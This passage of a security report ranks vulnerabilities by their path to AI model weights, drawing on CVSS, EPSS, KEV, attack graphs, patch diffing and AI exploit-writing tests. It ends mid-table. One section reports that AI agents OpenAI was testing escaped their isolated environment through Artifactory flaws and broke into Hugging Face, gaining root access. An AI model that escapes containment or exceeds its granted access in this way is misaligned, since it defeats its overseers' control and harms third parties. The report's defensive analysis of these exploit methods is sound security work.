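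One missed flaw does not show that EPSS is badly calibrated, since attackers can be expected to exploit a few of the many flaws with scores this low. CVSS scored the flaw high, but it scored the vLLM video flaw even higher, and there is no public evidence of attacks on the video flaw.

The dates for the main cases vary widely:

| Flaw | Public advisory | Fix | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
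| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Late 2023 | No patch; isolate the network | Intrusions from September 2023 |
| Triton chain | 4 August 2025 | Same day | None known in August 2025 |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | 26 November 2025 | Version 2.52.0 | KEV listing, 17 August 2026 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 2 February 2026 | Version 0.14.1 | None reported by OX Security |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 18 April 2026 | Version 0.12.3 | Attack on a decoy, 22 April 2026 |

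The four days for LMDeploy run to the first attempt that a purpose-built decoy recorded, while the 264 days for Ray's second flaw run to the date CISA confirmed exploitation, which could have started months earlier. The two figures therefore don't show how long attackers took to reach each system.

### Langflow in the KEV catalogue

Langflow, which also appears in KEV, is a tool for building AI agents and other workflows, not an inference server. It usually sends requests to models that run elsewhere, so it stores the keys for those services, which makes it attractive to attackers.

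In July 2026 CISA listed CVE-2026-55255, a Langflow flaw that lets a logged-in user run another user's workflow, as actively exploited. Attackers combined it with a second Langflow flaw to steal keys for AI model providers and Amazon's cloud, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). In early August CISA added CVE-2026-9198, also in Langflow. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, gives it a CVSS score of 9.8 and says that outsiders could use it to run code on a default installation. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Langflow 1.10.1 fixes it.

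A thief who steals a customer's key to a model provider can use the model at the victim's expense but can't copy its weights. A stolen cloud key could be much more damaging if it gives access to the storage where a company keeps its own weights. Langflow therefore deserves urgent patching wherever it shares a cloud account with the weight store, even though its KEV entries are not evidence of attacks on inference servers.

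### Why there is so little evidence of exploitation

Sysdig saw the attempt on LMDeploy because it had built a decoy for that program. Some of the Ray servers on the internet are also honeypots, so this kind of software gets some monitoring. But an ordinary honeypot waits for incoming connections, so it would miss an attack that reaches Ray through a developer's browser.

Disputes between researchers and vendors also keep some flaws out of scan results. The CVE programme marks a contested record as "disputed" without deciding who is right, and Oligo found that many scanners ignored such records. In early 2024 the OSV database did not include Ray's first flaw, although attackers had been using it for months. By November 2025 both OSV and NVD included it, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. A scanner that finds the flaw still cannot identify a version that fixes it, so the operator has to change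 the network or the settings.

Bundled and copied code is difficult to trace. An inventory that lists vLLM and OpenCV may omit the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, and an operator could update FFmpeg elsewhere on the machine without changing that copy. The ShadowMQ code is even harder to find because the developers pasted it into their own files, so a scanner that compares package names and versions has no separate package to look for.

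Advisories can also arrive late in the databases that scanners use. GitLab listed the vLLM video flaw on 2 February 2026, but the Python community's own advisory database added it only on 29 June, 147 days later, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) shows. That same day, Red Hat was still adding notices to the NVD record about corrected packages for its products that include vLLM. Anyone who relied on a single source could have missed the flaw, or the right fix, for almost five months.

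Some operators do not know that they run the software, so they cannot report attacks on it. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that developers often install Ray as a Python package within an AI project, so it may not appear in the company's list of applications. Sysdig makes the same point about LMDeploy, vLLM and similar tools, which teams frequently deploy without the usual security review.

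Unsafe settings, such as vLLM's unprotected traffic between machines, usually have no CVE, so KEV and EPSS cannot include them. Ray's missing authentication is an exception because researchers obtained a CVE for it over the developer's objections. According to the software security company Corgea, Ray 2.52.0 fixes the browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and offers authentication but leaves it off by default. A scanner could therefore report that an updated cluster is free of that flaw while anyone who can reach the cluster's management interface can still run programs on it.

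## Ranking flaws by their path to the model weights

A flaw's published CVSS score, EPSS score and KEV status are the same for every organisation. They leave out whether attackers can reach the vulnerable code on a particular system, what the affected machine can read, and how many more steps an attacker would need to reach the model's weights from there. CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting a score to local conditions, as Shimizu and Hashimoto note, but they do not describe routes from one machine to another. An operator can add these facts to the ranking with a short calculation, although some of the inputs are guesses.

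### The priority formula

The calculation estimates how much expected loss a fix prevents for each unit of work:

Priority = probability of exploitation × probability that exploitation leads to the weights × loss ÷ cost of the fix

If two fixes prevent the same expected loss, but one takes a day and the other takes four, the one-day fix has four times the priority.

The probability of exploitation is the chance that an attacker uses the flaw against this operator within a fixed period, such as 30 days. EPSS provides a starting value, but it forecasts attacks anywhere its sensors cover. The chance of an attack on this operator is some fraction of the EPSS score, and that fraction differs between flaws, so ranking by EPSS alone can give the wrong order. It is larger for a public gateway than for an internal machine, and it is zero if the vulnerable code can never run. The operator's attack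 logs can help set the fraction.

The path probability is the chance that an attacker who has exploited the flaw can then read the weights in usable form. To estimate it, an operator can list the files, memory and credentials that the compromised program can read, then trace the remaining steps to the weights. The value is close to 1 for a flaw that gives control of an inference server, and near zero for a flaw that only crashes it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has compromised the server and can already read unencrypted weights, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also starts from a fully compromised inference server. Both papers study how the attacker gets the weights out of the data centre, which limits on outgoing traffic can make harder.

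The loss is the harm the theft would do to the operator. Training cost is only a rough guide, because the owner still has the model. The harm comes from rivals who avoid paying for training and from people who run the model without its owner's safeguards. An operator with one model can use the same loss for every flaw, while an operator with several can assign a lower loss to flaws on machines that serve only an old, small model. The formula counts only stolen weights, so a flaw that exposes customers' prompts needs a separate estimate.

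Applying a fix takes staff time and testing on GPUs, and the service loses capacity while machines restart. A gateway patch usually takes much less time and capacity than a GPU driver update.

### Whether the vulnerable code can run

Most scanners compare version numbers with a database, so they report flaws in code that a program never uses. Reachability analysis tries to remove these reports by tracing which functions a program can call. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) applied it to 12 popular projects in the Go programming language and reduced 121 reported vulnerabilities to 31. This is possible because Go's vulnerability database names the affected functions. Most advisories elsewhere do not provide that information in machine-readable form.

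The analysis can also wrongly dismiss a flaw. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, ran two Python programs and recorded which functions executed. Their analysis tool had classified 123 functions in one program as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In the other program, 19 of 24 such functions ran. The researchers chose these programs because two existing maps of their function calls disagreed, so the error rates do not apply to Python software in general.

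The cause of the errors is common in Python, though. The tool missed calls where the program chooses a function or class while running, and calls that Python makes without a visible instruction in the code. One missing call hides every function reached only through it, and restoring four calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The researchers also tried a rule that changed doubtful "unreachable" results to "unknown". It caught about half of the errors in the first program but none of the five that involved security warnings.

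An operator should therefore lower the estimated probability of exploitation after an "unreachable" result, but not set it to zero. Running the program can confirm that a function is reachable but cannot show that it is unreachable, because a function that did not run in a test may still run in production.

Compiled libraries inside Python packages make the tracing harder. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) followed calls from Python into such libraries and found 39 packages that bundle a vulnerable library and can reach its vulnerable function. Similarly, the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV exposed vLLM to malicious videos.

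### Five invented flaws

In this invented example, an operator has five open flaws, all with the same loss and the same cost of repair, so the priority depends only on the two probabilities. The example uses the EPSS score as the probability of exploitation.

| Flaw | Component | CVSS | EPSS | Path probability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Gateway (in KEV) | 8.8 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
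| F2 | Inference server | 9.8 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| F3 | Internal scheduler | 9.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| F4 | Dashboard | 7.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| F5 | Container runtime | 7.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Three ways of ranking them give three different orders:

| Method | Order of repair |
|---|---|
| CVSS | F2, F3, F1, F5, F4 |
| KEV, then EPSS of 0.088 or more | F1, F3, F4 (F2 and F5 dropped) |
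| Priority formula | F3, F1, F2, F5, F4 |

The formula ranks the scheduler first because attackers are fairly likely to exploit it and an intruder there has a good chance of reaching the weights. The gateway ranks second because attackers are almost certain to exploit it, even though only one intrusion in 20 would lead to the weights.

The rule based on KEV and EPSS selects the dashboard for repair but not the inference server, whose priority is 18 times as high. Adding the severity condition that Shimizu and Hashimoto propose would not change the result, because all five flaws have a CVSS score above 7.

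CVSS selects the same top three flaws as the formula only because of the scores chosen for the example. CVSS scores don't account for where the weights are. They are also lower for flaws that require access to the machine, as container escapes usually do, even when that machine is close to the weights.

### An attacker who can exploit any flaw

EPSS is a poor guide to a state-level attacker, who may have the skill and money to exploit a flaw that others ignore. To represent such an attacker, the operator can replace every EPSS score with the same probability, here 0.3:

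| Flaw | Component | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | Inference server | 0.3 × 0.90 | 0.270 |
| F5 | Container runtime | 0.3 × 0.80 | 0.240 |
| F3 | Internal scheduler | 0.3 × 0.60 | 0.180 |
| F1 | Gateway | 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.015 |
| F4 | Dashboard | 0.3 × 0.01 | 0.003 |

The container runtime rises from fourth to second, and the gateway falls from second to fourth. The probability of 0.3 is the same for every flaw, so only the path probability affects their order. Replacing 0.3 with 0.1 or 0.8 would change the priority values but not the ranking.

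The inference server and the container runtime, which the KEV and EPSS rule dropped, now account for 72% of the total priority, up from 16% with the EPSS scores. A rule that looks efficient against ordinary criminals can therefore leave most of the risk from a state-level attacker in place.

The inference server and the scheduler are in the top three of both lists, so fixing them helps against both attackers. An operator with time for three repairs then only has to choose between the gateway and the container runtime. Because the gateway flaw is in KEV and the gateway is open to the internet, there is a strong case for fixing it first and starting tests of the container runtime update at the same time.

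Using 0.3 for everything is also too simple. An attacker usually must already be inside a container to exploit a flaw in its runtime, so the chance of exploiting F5 depends on whether another flaw, such as F2, lets the attacker in.

### Guessed path probabilities

An operator would have to guess most of the path probabilities in the example, and some parts of the ranking depend heavily on those guesses. In the EPSS version, the gateway outranks the inference server only if the gateway's path probability is above 0.04, and the estimate is 0.05. If the true value could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.25, the gateway could rank first, second or third. The scheduler's lead over the gateway is more secure, as it would last until the scheduler's path probability fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

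Attack graphs are a more systematic way to estimate these values. An attack graph records the access an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and the access they gain from it, then links these steps into routes. Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, built one for a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. Removing the vulnerability in the outer firewall left no route from external networks to the control equipment. With that vulnerability present, a single misconfiguration in the inner firewall let an attacker into a previously isolated zone.

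The firewall result applies only partly to an AI gateway, because a patched gateway still passes customers' requests, including malicious ones, to the inference server.

Miranda and colleagues also calculated probabilities. They multiplied the EPSS scores along each route and then estimated the chance that at least one route succeeds:

1 − (1 − route 1) × (1 − route 2) × … × (1 − route n)

For one device, an energy manager, the calculation gave 98.8% because it treated the 13 routes to the device as independent. However, all 13 end with the same flaw, which had an EPSS score of 33%. If that score is the chance that an attacker can exploit the flaw at all, the result for the device cannot exceed 33%, because every route fails without a working exploit. The same mistake would be easy to make with a hundred identical inference servers, by counting them as a hundred independent chances for an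 attacker when they share the same flaws.

EPSS scores are also the wrong input for the later steps of a route, where the operator needs to know whether an intruder already inside the network would succeed.

Data on the network can be missing too. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) define the probability of each step as the chance of exploiting the software multiplied by the chance of crossing the network connection. They had no realistic data for the second probability and set it to 1, so a closely guarded connection looks as easy to cross as an open one.

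When applied to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network attacked in 2015, the approach gave the highest expected impact to machines near the entry point, partly because each further step lowers the probability of success. The impact values came from CVSS, so an AI operator that copied it could underrate GPU hosts deep inside the network unless it assigned a much larger loss to the weights.

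Herttuainen and colleagues set the exploitability of every flaw on one machine to zero, recalculated the total impact and repeated this for each machine. This part of their method would transfer well to model serving, where an operator could use it to compare the benefit of securing the gateway, the scheduler or the GPU hosts.

A penetration test can replace some of the guesses with evidence. The operator gives testers control of one component, such as the gateway or a container, and sees whether they can reach the weights. If they succeed, a route exists, but their failure is weaker evidence that there is none, especially when the concern is a state-level attacker with far more time than the testers.

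### Upgrades that fix several flaws

One upgrade can fix many flaws, so the best order for upgrades can differ from the ranking of the flaws. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026) presents a planning tool that starts from each project's dependency graph, a map of the packages it installs and the other packages they require. The tool solves a set-cover problem to find the smallest set of upgrades that fixes every flaw with an available fix, then puts upgrades that fix KEV flaws first.

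Omondi tested the tool on 924 JavaScript projects with 937 fixable flaws between them, five of which were in KEV:

| Order of upgrades | Upgrades needed | First KEV fix | KEV timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEVGraph | 417 | Step 1 | 0.997 |
| Highest EPSS first | 417 | Step 1 | 0.989 |
| Highest CVSS first | 419 | Step 18 | 0.708 |
| Severity band, then alphabetical | 421 | Step 18 | 0.589 |

The timing score is higher for plans that fix KEV flaws earlier, and would be 1 for a plan that fixed them all at the first step. KEVGraph fixed two at step 1 and one at each of the next three steps, so its score is (417 + 417 + 416 + 415 + 414) ÷ (5 × 417) = 0.997.

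The first upgrade, to Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, fixed about 22 flaws, including two in KEV. One had an EPSS score of 0.048, so a threshold of 0.088 would have excluded it. The other scored above 0.35, and an operator who installed the upgrade because of that score would have fixed both.

KEVGraph's near-perfect score is expected, because the tool sorts by KEV status and the score measures how early KEV flaws are fixed. The EPSS result is more informative. Its score implies that the EPSS order fixed all five KEV flaws within 25 steps, while the CVSS order took 251. But five flaws are too few to show how large the difference would be elsewhere, and a separate test on 300 Python projects included only one KEV flaw.

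For model weights, an operator could replace KEV status with the priority formula, adding up the expected losses from all the flaws an upgrade fixes and dividing the total by the cost of the upgrade. Suppose one new machine image fixes both the inference server and the container runtime in the invented example, for the cost of a single repair. Its priority would be 0.036 + 0.008 = 0.044, almost equal to the gateway's 0.045. Against the state-level attacker it would be 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.51, nearly three times the scheduler's. The sum slightly overstates the benefit, because an attacker could use both flaws in the same theft.

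KEVGraph itself would not find that upgrade because it covers only software installed through package managers, which leaves out most container runtimes and GPU drivers. It also counts flaws in code that never runs, and it treats each upgrade as independent, which is unrealistic for an inference server.

### Why "publicly exposed" can understate the risk

Public exposure is one of the four variables in CISA's BOD 26-04, and a weight store usually doesn't count as exposed because it has no public address. But an attacker who takes over the inference server gains its permission to download the weights. The attacker can also reach any flaw in the store's own software, even though the directive's table may allow 60 days or longer to fix it.

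FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) defines the stricter test that cloud providers must apply. A flaw is "internet-reachable" if data from the internet can trigger it, even if the data passes through other systems first. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a public application and the application passes them to a database on a private network. If the provider filters out the harmful data before it reaches the vulnerable software, the flaw no longer counts as internet-reachable.

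Even this test can miss the danger to a weight store, because an attacker with the inference server's credentials can send the store an ordinary download request that contains no harmful data for a filter to detect. FedRAMP also recommends considering how important the affected system is, what privileges an attacker would gain and how the flaw interacts with other flaws. Those factors are closer to the path probability, but the rules give no method for combining them.

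The required impact rating, from N1 to N5, is based on harm to the federal agencies that use the service. If a thief copies the weights and the service keeps running normally, the agencies may notice almost no effect, and the flaw could receive the lowest rating. A provider that wants to protect its weights therefore has to estimate its own loss separately.

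## How quickly exploits and patches follow disclosure

Prioritising flaws protects a system only if the fixes arrive before working exploits do. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw. In tests Anthropic published in June 2026, an AI model produced its first working exploit from a patch in less than an hour. So far, though, known attacks have not risen as sharply as disclosed flaws.

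### How a patch reveals the flaw

A security patch changes the faulty code, so an attacker can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, a technique called patch diffing. Anyone can read the change directly in open-source software such as vLLM. If the software is closed, as Windows is, the attacker compares the compiled programs using tools that reconstruct approximate source code. The attacker then looks for an input that crashes the old version but not the new one, which confirms the flaw's location. The last and hardest step is to turn the crash into control of the program.

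Turning a disclosed flaw into a working exploit used to take specialists weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks to appear. The table shows how long a system is exposed to a working exploit if its operator installs the fix on day 43 or on day 3, which is CISA's shortest deadline.

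| Exploit ready after | Exposure if fixed on day 43 | Exposure if fixed on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 days | None | None |
| 14 days | 29 days | None |
| 1 hour | About 43 days | About 3 days |

Even in the last row, a ranking that puts the right flaw first removes most of the exposure. But it has to put that flaw first on the day the patch is released, probably before anyone has reported an attack.

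### How long repairs take

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations and gives two measures of remediation. The first is the share of KEV flaws that organisations fully remediated, which fell from 38% to 26%, according to CyberScoop. Taken literally, "fully remediated" excludes a flaw that an organisation has patched on only 99 of its 100 affected servers.

The second measure is the median time "for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection", which rose from 32 days to 43. The phrase most likely means that the count starts when a scanner detects the flaw, not when the vendor discloses it. If so, the figure leaves out any delay before detection, which can last months for AI software that scanners' databases are slow to cover. The 43 days must describe either completed repairs or individual detections, rather than the typical wait for all KEV flaws,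 because most of those flaws had no completed repair.

Heavier workloads explain at least part of the decline. The median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, and CyberScoop gives the earlier median as 11 KEV flaws. A 50% increase would bring that to 16.5. Organisations may therefore have repaired about as many flaws as before, since 38% of 11 is 4.2 and 26% of 16.5 is 4.3. AI is an unlikely cause because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

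Qualys, which sells patching software, supplied the repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts more than one billion of them over four annual reports. An operator of inference servers would do better to time its own repairs, from the first public advisory to the restart of the last affected machine.

### Exploits written from recent patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well the company's models could write exploits from recent patches. Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest.

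| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18, all in the JavaScript engine | 21, all for flaws that raise a user's privileges |
| Material supplied | Public code change, severity rating, old and new builds | Old and new programs, reconstructed code, Microsoft's advisory |
| Flaws Mythos could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Mythos | 8 | 8 |
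| Best result by another model | 2 | 0 |

The models worked without internet access and had three attempts at each flaw. A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, and did so only on the unpatched version. A Windows exploit had to turn an ordinary user into SYSTEM, the account with full control of the machine. Mythos wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each.

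Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before it releases the updated browser. The median gap between the two was 19 days, during which an attacker could study a fix that ordinary users could not yet install. Open-source inference servers can have the same problem when their developers merge a fix before releasing it.

The test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. The models also started with the security fix already identified, while an attacker watching an open-source project has to pick it out from routine changes. The reported times count only the fastest successful attempt at each flaw. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further work. Anthropic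 also has a commercial interest in showing what its models can do.

Despite those limits, the Windows results cast doubt on forecasts that assume exploitation requires scarce human skill. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". EPSS may have a similar weakness, since an attacker who writes a private exploit for about $2,000 publishes no code that would raise the score.

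### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. At the launch, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

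In May 2026 Anthropic counted 23,019 candidate findings, of which 1,726 were confirmed and 97 were patched upstream, meaning in the original software's code. Someone has to check each candidate, so the unconfirmed ones are not necessarily false alarms. Only about one in 18 confirmed flaws had a fix. Anthropic's project was then less than two months old, and developers often have 90 days to prepare a fix, so that share probably rose later.

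A later study of publicly disclosed flaws, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026), compared the Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with firms that did not have the model. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, measured how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures changed after the launch than the other firms' did.

His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from access throughout. Relative to them, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month. The rise was about 40%, with much weaker statistical support, relative to a second group of 26 large firms outside China, including chip makers, security vendors and banks. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project on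 2 June. Adding nine Russian firms to the Chinese group left the main result unchanged.

The vendors did not get slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported, and Linux distributions still shipped fixes in a median of one day. But Mosk could not observe when users installed the fixes, which is the stage Verizon's figures describe. He also notes Anthropic's report that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Vendors may therefore struggle with flaws not yet in any public record.

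### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Mosk used CISA's KEV catalogue and VulnCheck's larger list to date the first known attack on each flaw. The table shows the change in the Glasswing firms' results relative to each comparison group, in percentage points. The firms' average before the launch is in brackets, and an asterisk marks changes that are significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome for each disclosed flaw | Against Chinese firms | Against large non-Chinese firms |
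|---|---|---|
| Exploited within 1 month | −0.92* (1.42) | −0.61 (1.64) |
| Exploited within 3 months | −0.78 (1.73) | −1.24* (1.89) |
| Exploited by the day of disclosure (zero-day) | −0.85* (1.20) | −0.87* (1.42) |
| Public exploit code within 1 month | −1.53* (2.84) | +0.24 (2.37) |
| Public exploit code within 3 months | −0.71 (3.64) | +0.95 (3.15) |
| EPSS score after 1 month | −0.10 (0.16) | +0.12 (0.28) |
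| EPSS score after 3 months | +0.14 (0.30) | +0.12 (0.41) |

The share of flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the others. The number of zero-days did not change, so the lower share does not show that defenders found flaws before attackers could use them. The share can fall because firms disclose more flaws that are not zero-days. Before the launch, the 13 Glasswing firms disclosed about 377 flaws a month. With four zero-days among them, the share is 1.1%. Adding the roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, none of them a zero-day, lowers the share to 0.5%.

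This dilution is almost automatic, because defenders often discover a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a model that scans code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting. A fall in the number of zero-days would be evidence of pre-emption. Mosk expects any such fall to take time, since before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. With only about four zero-days a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect this early.

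Mosk concludes in his abstract that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", which is more than these results show. The extra flaws did not lead to a detectable rise in exploitation, but nobody knows how many of them attackers would have found. The comparison with Chinese firms also rests on only eight exploited flaws for those firms and 59 for the Glasswing firms. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established, and a moderate rise in attacks would not be detectable in his counts.

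The results for exploit code depend on the comparison group. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the share of flaws with public exploit code did not change significantly, so the number of such flaws grew roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. His EPSS results have such a wide margin of error that the average score one month after disclosure could have roughly doubled without the test detecting it.

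### The flaws used against Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They first got past OpenAI's network controls through flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. They then used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing, along with login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, to gain root access to at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster. On a model-serving system, that access could expose the model weights.

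OpenAI's technical report identifies two other flaws by CVE, but the agents used them against OpenAI's own systems, and neither flaw contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Flaw | Used in July | CVE at the time | KEV listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory flaws on the route to the internet | 8 to 9 July | None | Not possible without a CVE |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | From 11 July | None | Not possible without a CVE |
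| Artifactory's image cache, CVE-2026-66384 | From 9 July | None; assigned later | 27 August |
| Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362 | 19 July | Yes | Late August |

At the time, EPSS could score only the kernel flaw, because it covers only published CVEs. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in an update to its account that the models had reached the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory. Hugging Face had published neither a CVE nor a patch advisory for the two flaws in its dataset processing when Secure Blink reported on the intrusion. A ranking of published vulnerabilities therefore could not have put these flaws in a repair queue, and patching software would not have revoked the exposed credentials.

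JFrog later fixed the Artifactory flaws. ToolsLib (2026) relays a list of eight CVEs, which it credits to OpenAI's findings and links to version 7.161.15. One Artifactory record, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), is dated 27 July, two weeks after the intrusion ended, and gives a CVSS score of 8.8. OpenAI's report does not match these CVEs to the flaws used to reach Hugging Face.

The kernel flaw is a better test of ranking because it was already public. A researcher submitted a demonstration exploit on 4 July, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, and OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit 15 days later. Paganini's (2026) *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* reports that CISA added the flaw to KEV only in late August. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* shows a CVSS score of 7.8 and an EPSS score of 1% after that listing. If the EPSS score was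 similar in July, a rule based on KEV and an EPSS threshold of 8.8% would not have prioritised the flaw then. The federal table would have allowed at least 60 days to fix it on an internal machine.

A human reviewer might also have delayed patching CVE-2026-53362. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) assessed 481 kernel flaws on 24 July and concluded that none needed an emergency patch in general, although a few were urgent for particular systems. The review probably covered CVE-2026-53362, since it also covered a flaw with a similar number.

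Vulnerability records can conflict even after an attack, as they do for the image-cache flaw. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* shows a CVSS score of 5.3, an EPSS score of 1% and a KEV listing, but CISA's own SSVC assessment on the same page lists exploitation as "none". An operator who relied on the SSVC value alone would have missed the confirmed attack.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. The company says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but that depends on which event is counted as the first. According to OpenAI, its agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory by 26 May and took administrator control of it on 26 June, well before the July intrusion. Faster patching would not have helped while nobody understood what the agents were doing.

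### Whether to wait for evidence of exploitation

The growing number of findings is a good reason to rank them. The Center for Internet Security describes a backlog that has outgrown the capacity to fix it, and Mosk's results suggest that attackers ignored most of the added flaws. Treating every new disclosure as an emergency would therefore spend scarce maintenance time on flaws that few attackers exploit.

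More findings also make the ranking less efficient. Suppose disclosures double, the distribution of EPSS scores stays the same, and attackers exploit no more flaws than before. A fixed threshold would then select twice as many flaws, and the share that attackers exploit would fall by half.

Faster exploit writing creates a different problem, because KEV lists a flaw only after there is evidence of an attack, which can be too late for the first victims. In Mosk's data on flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, 57% of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products were already under attack when published. For the thousands of vendors outside his named groups, the figure was 41%, and the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 17 days.

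A 17-day median is well short of Verizon's 43 days for repairs, so a KEV listing can still prompt many organisations to patch sooner, which protects those that attackers have not yet reached. The authorities can also act quickly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) dates a later Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329, to 28 August and its KEV listing to 2 September. Even so, SecurityWeek reported that attacks had started within days of disclosure, and the attacker who targeted an LMDeploy decoy needed less than four days. A company with unusually valuable weights may also be one of the first targets, in which case it would get no warning from attacks on others.

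Mosk's figures cannot show whether AI has already shortened the interval. His data include only five flaws from the launch period that attackers first exploited within 90 days after disclosure, and those attackers did not have Mythos. Anthropic's tests show what attackers could do with a comparable model. The Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence that such attacks need little compute, since JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours.

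It therefore makes sense to patch serious flaws quickly, whatever their score, on the inference server and any machine that holds the weights, as well as on the gateway. The operator can judge from the advisory and its own network whether a flaw could give an attacker control of one of these systems, and start testing the patch on the day it appears. Patching this way requires more frequent restarts and spare GPUs to cover them.

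## Undisclosed vulnerabilities and state-level attackers

KEV and EPSS can rank only vulnerabilities that have a CVE, so they leave out zero-days known only to attackers. They also tend to underrate disclosed flaws that attackers use against very few targets. Both problems matter most with state-level attackers, who can find or buy zero-days and try to avoid detection. States exploit known flaws too, so prompt patching still makes their work harder. The risk that remains after patching depends on how likely a zero-day attack is to succeed.

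### How a ranking can miss an attack

Lowering the EPSS threshold does not help with an undisclosed zero-day, because the flaw has no score. It enters the ranking only after someone other than the attacker finds it and publishes a record.

A disclosed flaw can keep a low score because almost nobody sees the attacks that use it. Suppose defenders detect and report 1% of those attacks. A criminal who attacks 300 machines has about a 95% chance of causing at least one report, while a state that attacks three has about a 3% chance. The state's attacks would probably be missing from the data behind KEV and EPSS, however much harm they did.

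Evidence of exploitation can also arrive after the damage is done. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2025 case in which someone claiming a link to the criminal group CL0P emailed executives at many companies, alleging the theft of data from Oracle E-Business Suite, a set of business programs. Google began tracking the campaign in late September, but the attacker had been exploiting at least one zero-day in the software since 9 August or earlier. These victims found out because the criminals wanted money, whereas a state that copies model weights has no reason to tell the owner.

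Patching serious flaws quickly, whatever their score, compensates for low scores and late evidence of exploitation, but it does not help against zero-days because no patch exists for them.

### RAND's estimates for each class of attacker

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND lists 38 ways to steal them and estimates how feasible each one is for its five classes of attacker. Four of the 38 involve running unauthorised code through a software flaw. RAND gives each a score from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities:

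| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw with a patch, on a system not yet updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
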